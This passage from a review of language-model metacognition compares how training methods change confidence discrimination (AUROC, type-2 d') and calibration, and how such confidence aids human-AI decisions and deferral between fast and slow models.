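The AUROC gains alone don't show whether the models became better at judging their own knowledge, because the two larger ones also gave many more right answers. Suppose training had left the 3-billion-parameter model's confidence unchanged and only corrected some wrong answers that already had confidence typical of right ones. Its AUROC would still have risen from about 0.69 to 0.755, which accounts for 0.06 of the actual 0.15 rise. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the same calculation accounts for about 0.05 of a 0.07 rise. The clearest evidence that this judgment improved comes from the smallest model, whose AUROC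 rose by 0.08 while its accuracy barely changed.

Another training method supports the view that a model's confidence can get better at separating right answers from wrong ones without its accuracy improving. With GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, the 3-billion-parameter model reached a type-2 d' of 0.87 while its accuracy stayed at 35 percent. The researchers report no AUROC for that version either.

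The gain carried over to three other sets of factual questions, where type-2 d' rose in all three Qwen models. In a stronger test, the smallest model learned invented facts before the ESMA training, which used only ordinary trivia. On questions about the invented facts, its type-2 d' rose from 0.20 to 0.65, while accuracy stayed near 51 percent. Familiarity with real topics can't explain that gain. Gains were smaller on school science questions that require some reasoning, for example from 0.08 to 0.22 in the smallest model. All these transfer results rely on type-2 d' alone, so a shift in the criterion could still have contributed to them.

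A model could also become more sensitive and still say "Yes" too often. On Natural Questions, the 3-billion-parameter model's type-2 d' rose from 0.34 to 0.84, but the share of questions on which its "Yes" or "No" matched whether its answer was correct fell from 83 to 62 percent. The reported rates imply that it claimed to know the answer to about half the questions, although it got only 23 percent of all the questions right.

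### Better calibration with little better discrimination

The same paper also tested calibration fine-tuning, with almost the opposite results. The method reduced the three Qwen models' ECE from 61–80 percent to 2–8 percent, but their AUROCs rose by only 0.03 to 0.04, and accuracy stayed within about 1.5 points. A third method, R-Tuning, teaches a model to refuse questions outside its knowledge. It raised the model's score on that objective from 15 to 93 percent, but type-2 d' fell from 0.44 to −0.24 and accuracy halved.

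Other training studies also find that discrimination and calibration can change separately. *EpiCaR* (2026) trained small Llama models on one set of mathematics problems and tested them on GSM8K. The 1-billion-parameter model's AUROC was 0.645 with this method and 0.478 after ordinary self-training, in which a model learns from its own solutions. Some versions still had a high ECE. *EpiCaR* suggests that its training teaches a model to distinguish right solutions from wrong ones without directly matching its stated confidence to its accuracy. The method also trains reasoning, so part of the AUROC difference may come from changes in the model's answers.

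*CALIBER* found a similar trade-off on questions outside the subject used for training. Two competing methods sometimes had a slightly higher AUROC than CALIBER but worse calibration. On one set of factual questions, CALIBER had the higher AUROC and a competitor had the lower ECE.

### Accuracy near the training data, consistency elsewhere

A model trained to predict its own accuracy might learn to detect its errors, or it might learn to report how strongly it favours one answer. These usually go together, because an answer the model strongly favours is more likely to be right. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, separated them by using multiple-choice questions and reading the probability that a model gave to every option. They define accuracy on a question as the probability of the right option, and consistency as

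consistency = 1 − H / log M

where H is the entropy of the probabilities and M is the number of options. Consistency is 0 if all options are equally likely and 1 if one option has all the probability. Three cases with four options show how it can differ from accuracy:

| Right option | Each wrong option | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
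| 0.01 | 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.88 |

Trained confidence should be high only in the first row if it follows accuracy, but equally high in the first and third rows if it follows consistency.

Yax and colleagues trained ten open models on science, medical and arithmetic questions, and reserved whole topics for testing, such as philosophy in the science questions and ophthalmology in the medical ones. Before a model answered, a small added component called a probe read its internal state and predicted its accuracy. The accuracy being predicted was always the original model's, because the trained version could no longer answer questions. Changed answers therefore can't explain the results, but the trained version is predicting the original model's accuracy, not rating answers of its own.

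The correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.04 before training and 0.73 afterwards. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the effect of training, since the first figure comes from stated percentages and the second from the probe. Unlike AUROC, correlation also depends on the spacing of the confidence values as well as their order, though neither measure changes if every value shifts by the same amount.

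On the reserved medical topics, the confidence of one model, Qwen3.5-9B, correlated more strongly with its consistency (0.94) than with its accuracy (0.81). Confidence formed a U when plotted against accuracy. It was high where the model strongly favoured the right option, lower where the model was undecided, and high again on many questions where the model strongly favoured a wrong option. The model never predicted an accuracy below 25 percent, the level of guessing, although its actual accuracy was lower than that on many questions. Accuracy falls that low only when the model prefers a wrong option, and a model that could detect this would presumably choose another.

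For arithmetic, the pattern reversed, and confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). The reserved topic was easy multiplication, which resembles the easy addition and harder multiplication in the training set. When the models trained on arithmetic predicted their accuracy on science or medicine, their confidence followed consistency again. The further a question was from the training data, the more closely confidence matched consistency rather than accuracy (a correlation of 0.49).

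On the science and medical questions, confidence followed consistency early in training. Later it came to follow accuracy on the training questions, but not on the reserved topics. Yax and colleagues compare the consistency signal to first-person knowledge, since it depends on the model's own state, and the accuracy signal to what an outside observer could learn by watching which questions the model gets right. By this account, the arithmetic result doesn't require introspection, because a model could learn from examples how its accuracy depends on the operation and the size of the numbers. Training a different model to predict the same accuracies would test this, but Yax and colleagues report no such experiment.

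Yax and colleagues repeated the training with the probe in the middle of the network, to test whether it had found consistency only because it sat at the end, where the model is about to produce its option probabilities. Confidence still followed consistency, but the advantage of accuracy on arithmetic almost disappeared.

The gains in the first experiment show that consistency is a useful basis for confidence, but it can't reveal an error that the model makes every time. Suppose a model gives 70 right answers, all highly consistent, and 30 wrong ones, of which 15 are just as consistent. Confidence based on consistency can identify the other 15 errors perfectly, but its AUROC is only (15 × 1 + 15 × 0.5) / 30 = 0.75. Calibration training doesn't fix this, because the model can report 82 percent for the 85 consistent answers and zero for the rest, which makes its ECE practically zero while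 half of its errors still have the same confidence as its right answers.

*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) found that such errors stay as frequent or become more frequent as models grow, and that four common types of error detection all had clear weaknesses in detecting them. Adding a probe that draws on a second model improved detection, probably because the second model doesn't always make the same mistakes.

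## Effects on decisions made with a model's confidence

Training raised GPT-4.1-mini's average AUROC on new question sets from 0.65 to as much as 0.74. The value of such a gain depends on how people use the answers. The simplest use is to discard the least confident ones. In Cacioli's study of open questions, keeping only the more confident half raised accuracy by 17 to 26 points. If a decision involves a second source of answers, such as a person or a slower model, the benefit also depends on how good that source is.

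Lee, Pruitt and colleagues (2025), in *Metacognitive sensitivity*, argue that AI systems should report both their confidence in each answer and how well their confidence has separated right answers from wrong ones in the past. People tend to trust a confident system more, even when it is wrong. The article presents no new data and relies mainly on a 2010 experiment by Bahrami and colleagues, in which pairs of people looked for a higher-contrast patch and discussed their answers when they disagreed. Sharing confidence helped pairs of similar ability, but combining answers did harm when one person was much worse than the other. A later study found that pairs gained more when their members had higher metacognitive sensitivity on average. Both studies involved conversations between people, so they only suggest what might happen with a model.

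### Following or overruling a model's answer

Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, calculate how much a person should gain from a model's confidence. Suppose the person is right with probability h on every question and the model with probability θ. On a log-odds scale, the model's confidence is normally distributed for both right and wrong answers, with equal spread and means d standard deviations apart, so its AUROC is Φ(d/√2). The person knows how often the model is right at each level of confidence. The best policy is to follow the model when that rate is above h and otherwise to keep one's own answer. This gives

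joint accuracy = h × [θ Φ(r) + (1 − θ) Φ(r + d)] + θ × [1 − Φ(r)]

r = (logit(h) − logit(θ)) / d − d/2

where logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x)). Φ(r) is the share of the model's right answers that the person sets aside, and Φ(r + d) is the share of its wrong answers. The first term counts the person's own right answers and the second counts the right answers taken from the model.

For example, a person who is right 70 percent of the time could use either of two models on 1,000 questions:

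| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy alone | 70% | 75% |
| AUROC | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Right answers set aside | 162 | 142 |
| Wrong answers set aside | 230 | 75 |
| Person's right answers to those questions | 275 | 152 |
| Right answers taken from the model | 538 | 608 |
| Total right | 813 | 760 |

Model A is less accurate than Model B but leads to 53 more right answers, because the person can tell which of its answers to replace. Model B would need an accuracy of about 81 percent to match it. But if the person is right only half the time, 75 percent of the final answers are right with either model, and if the person is less accurate than that, Model B is better. Someone who is nearly always wrong does best by always following the model, so only the model's accuracy matters.

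The formula also assumes that the person does as well on the questions where the model is unsure as on the others, but the same questions are often hard for both people and models. If the person got only half of the roughly 390 questions set aside from Model A right, the total would drop to about 734, which is worse than always following Model B. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (Burleigh, 2026) gives some evidence of shared difficulty. Three small models graded students' explanations of mathematics problems, and all three were less confident where human graders disagreed or took longer.

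Li and Steyvers tested their predictions on 110 people, who watched coloured dots for three seconds and chose which of four colours was most common. Each person gave an answer and a confidence rating, saw an AI assistant's answer and confidence, and could then change their own. They learned the right answer after each of the 100 trials. Li and Steyvers set each assistant's accuracy and AUROC. The predictions in the table come from applying the formula to each group's accuracy without help.

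| Assistant's accuracy | Assistant's AUROC | People alone | Predicted with help | Observed with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 66% | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 71% | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 75% | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 82% | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% | 78% |

People did better with the 55 percent assistant than with the first three, although it was 11 points less accurate. All three differences were significant after allowing for whether people's first answers were right. But an AUROC of 0.99 is far above what language models usually achieve. The rise from 0.76 to 0.89 is more realistic, and it added about four points. Every display also had the same numbers of dots, 150 of one colour and 100 of each of the others, so the task had little of the shared difficulty that would reduce the benefit on real questions.

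### Learning what the percentages mean

The formula works only if the person knows how accurate the model is at each confidence level. If the model is overconfident, its percentages overstate its accuracy, so the person has to learn how accurate it is at each level. Li and Steyvers (2026) studied this in *Learning to Trust*, with 200 people and a similar task. Without telling participants, they made the numbers of dots equal, so only the assistant's confidence could help people judge whether its answer was "correct". The assistant was right half the time, and people got feedback after each of 50 trials.

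| Assistant | Typical confidence when right | Typical confidence when wrong | People's accuracy, first 10 trials | Last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

Overconfidence misled people at first, but by the end it made no difference. Reversed confidence was much harder to use. Of the people given it, 44 percent were still at or below 60 percent accuracy over the last 20 trials, compared with less than 15 percent in the other groups. The reversal shows up in the assistant's AUROC, which is close to 0, but would not show up in normalised metacognitive information, which ignores the order of the ratings.

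Learning would probably be slower with a real model. An ideal observer could have judged these assistants with 97 percent accuracy, whereas a typical language model's confidence levels for right and wrong answers overlap much more. Most users also don't find out after every answer whether it was right. Calibration therefore matters most to new or occasional users, who have to take the percentages at face value.

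Better calibration can't replace discrimination. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found that a model's confidence was similar for right and wrong answers on some datasets, and suggested better calibration as a way to help people and AI work together. But rescaling the confidence wouldn't show users which answers to replace.

### Choosing between two models

A system with two models could use their confidence to decide which answer to accept. Trinh and colleagues built a selector of this kind for models that classify pictures:

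1. Run both models on the first 100 pictures and estimate each one's meta-d' with Fleming's hierarchical Bayesian method.
2. For every new picture, give the selector four numbers: each model's confidence and each model's latest meta-d'.
3. Let the selector choose a model, and reward it if that model is right. The selector is a contextual bandit, an algorithm that learns from rewards which option works best in which circumstances.
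4. Recalculate meta-d' every 50 pictures from the latest 100.

After 1,000 pictures, the selector was 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points more accurate than the better model in each of four pairs. For two pairs of models trained on both pictures and text, it was 0.1 and 1.0 points more accurate after 4,000 pictures.

These gains aren't evidence that meta-d' helped, because Trinh and colleagues didn't test a selector that used only the two confidences. Their selector scores each model by a weighted sum of the four numbers, so a higher meta-d' changes its preference for a model by the same amount whether that model is sure or unsure about the current picture. Ideally, a higher meta-d' would make the selector rely more on the model's confidence, which would require multiplying meta-d' by confidence.

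The baselines are puzzling too, because the accuracy of at least one classifier, EfficientNet or ViT, must have differed by 4 percentage points or more between pairs, which is more than the largest gain. When those two were paired, the better one was right 66.4 percent of the time, but the best model in ViT's other pair scored only 62.4 percent, and the best in EfficientNet's other pair 54.8 percent.

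The selector also needs the right answer after every picture, which is rarely available in practice. Without that feedback, a simple alternative is to accept the answer from whichever model is more confident. This requires calibration as well as discrimination, because 90 percent from one model and 80 percent from another are comparable only if each percentage matches how often that model is right when it reports it. If one model is much more overconfident than the other, this rule can lead to poor choices even when both have an excellent AUROC.

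### Passing hard cases to a slower model

Another way to combine models is to let a fast one answer first and pass the questions it is least confident about to a slower one. Bailo (2026), in *System Switch*, tried this in Doom, a shooting game. Small models read a description of the situation and chose a command, such as attacking an enemy or opening a door. A rule-based program supplied the right answers to 600 questions. The slower model, Qwen3.6 with reasoning, got 69 percent right on its own.

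| Fast model | Accuracy | AUROC, overall | AUROC within categories | Accuracy after passing on 30% | Gain over passing on a random 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laya, base | 56% | 0.89 | 0.52 | 75% | +15 points |
| Laya, typed-decisions | 59% | 0.77 | 0.65 | 67% | +5 points |
| Kev 9B | 60% | 0.61 | 0.74 | 62% | −1 point |
| Strands Decider | 59% | 0.60 | 0.77 | 60% | −2 points |

The AUROC within categories compares right and wrong answers only when the correct command was of the same type. It can be much lower than the overall AUROC if a model's confidence differs between categories but not within them. For example, a model might answer 100 questions about fights with 90 percent confidence and get 90 right, then answer 100 about exits with 50 percent confidence and get 20 right. Within each category the AUROC is 0.5, because all the answers have the same confidence. Over all 200 questions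 it is 0.85, because most right answers are about fights and most errors are about exits. Not using the model's answers to the less confident half would remove 80 of the 90 errors.

The base version of Laya behaves much like this. It got about 98 percent of the fights right and none of the exits, and its confidence was higher for fights. Strands Decider has the opposite problem. Its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones fairly well within a category, but less well when all the questions are ranked together, because its confidence also differs between categories.

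Overall AUROC is the right measure for this decision because the 30 percent is chosen from all categories together. Across nine fast models, each tested with two orders of the options, the rank correlation between overall AUROC and the gain over random deferral was 0.87. AUROC within a category matters to someone who uses a model for only one kind of question. For example, a hospital department shouldn't rely on a high AUROC from a general medical test if the model's confidence only separates easy specialties from hard ones.

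Bailo chose the base version of Laya and the 30 percent rate on the same questions used to measure the gain. When he made these choices on half of the games and tested them on the other half, the gain over random deferral was 13 points, or 8 when the fast models saw the options in random order. The combination was not clearly better than the slower model alone in either case, so its benefit is similar accuracy with far fewer calls to the slower model, at least when there is time to wait. In the live game, where a decision was due every half second, no version of the system reached the exit.

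AUROC also doesn't measure whether the second model can correct the first one's errors. doomGemma, a fast model trained for the game, had an AUROC of 0.86 and was right 86 percent of the time. Passing 30 percent of its answers to the less accurate Qwen3.6 lowered the combined accuracy to 84 percent, though random deferral did worse. Shared mistakes cause a similar problem in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a study of automatic grading. A fast grader's confidence had an AUROC of 0.57 to 0.70 on six of seven sets of graded work. But a combined system can beat the slower grader only on cases that the fast grader keeps and gets right and the slower one would get wrong. Each set had at most 14 such cases.

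Burleigh had more success with 2,100 grading decisions. Claude Haiku 4.5 had an AUROC of 0.857 and passed its less confident decisions to Claude Opus 4.6. Together, the two models had a chance-corrected agreement with human graders of 0.802, compared with 0.819 for Opus alone, and cost 76 percent less. Haiku alone reached 0.783, so using it instead of Opus would have lowered agreement only slightly. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite used only three different ratings, nearly all close to the maximum, and no cutoff brought it near the accuracy of the larger Gemini model. A reader couldn't tell this from its AUROC of 0.678.

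The best share of cases to defer has to be found by testing. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that accuracy in detecting false statements peaked for three kinds of error when the first model deferred 20 to 30 percent of cases. For another kind, any deferral reduced accuracy.

### Costs, thresholds and efficiency

The hundred answers from the first section show when a ranking is enough and when the percentages matter. Suppose that checking an answer costs 1 unit and always corrects an error, while an unchecked error costs 5. A user should then check every answer with more than a 20 percent chance of being wrong. This is what happens if the user takes the stated confidence literally:

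| Stated confidence | AUROC | Answers checked | Errors missed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95, 70 and 40 | 0.74 | 54 | 6 | 84 |
| 99, 98 and 97 | 0.74 | 0 | 30 | 150 |
| 70 for every answer | 0.50 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

The inflated percentages lead to the highest cost, even though they rank the answers as well as the first set does. With a fixed budget of 25 checks, the first two sets would be equally useful, because the user would check the same 25 answers with either. Choosing which answers to check first therefore depends on raw sensitivity, while choosing how many to check also depends on calibration. Even with a fixed budget, the share of errors among the 25 least confident answers is more directly relevant than the AUROC, which is only a summary.

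Efficiency is more useful to a developer who wants to know what to improve. Servajean and Servajean found an M-ratio of 0.65 for DeepSeek on spoken and written sentences, so a finer rating scale or another source of confidence is worth trying. If the M-ratio were close to 1 and the scale already fine enough, better confidence would mostly require a model that was better at the task.

Lee and colleagues suggest that efficiency might also help users, because a ratio with an ideal value of 1 is easier to understand than a meta-d' of 3.2. But an ideal observer with a d' of 0.5 has an M-ratio of 1 even though it is right only 60 percent of the time and has an AUROC of 0.58. Users who saw only the M-ratio could easily trust the observer's confidence too much. Two other proposals from Lee and colleagues seem safer. One is a simple scale from no sensitivity to high sensitivity. The other is a five-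 to ten-minute demonstration in which users compare a system whose confidence tracks its errors with one whose confidence does not.
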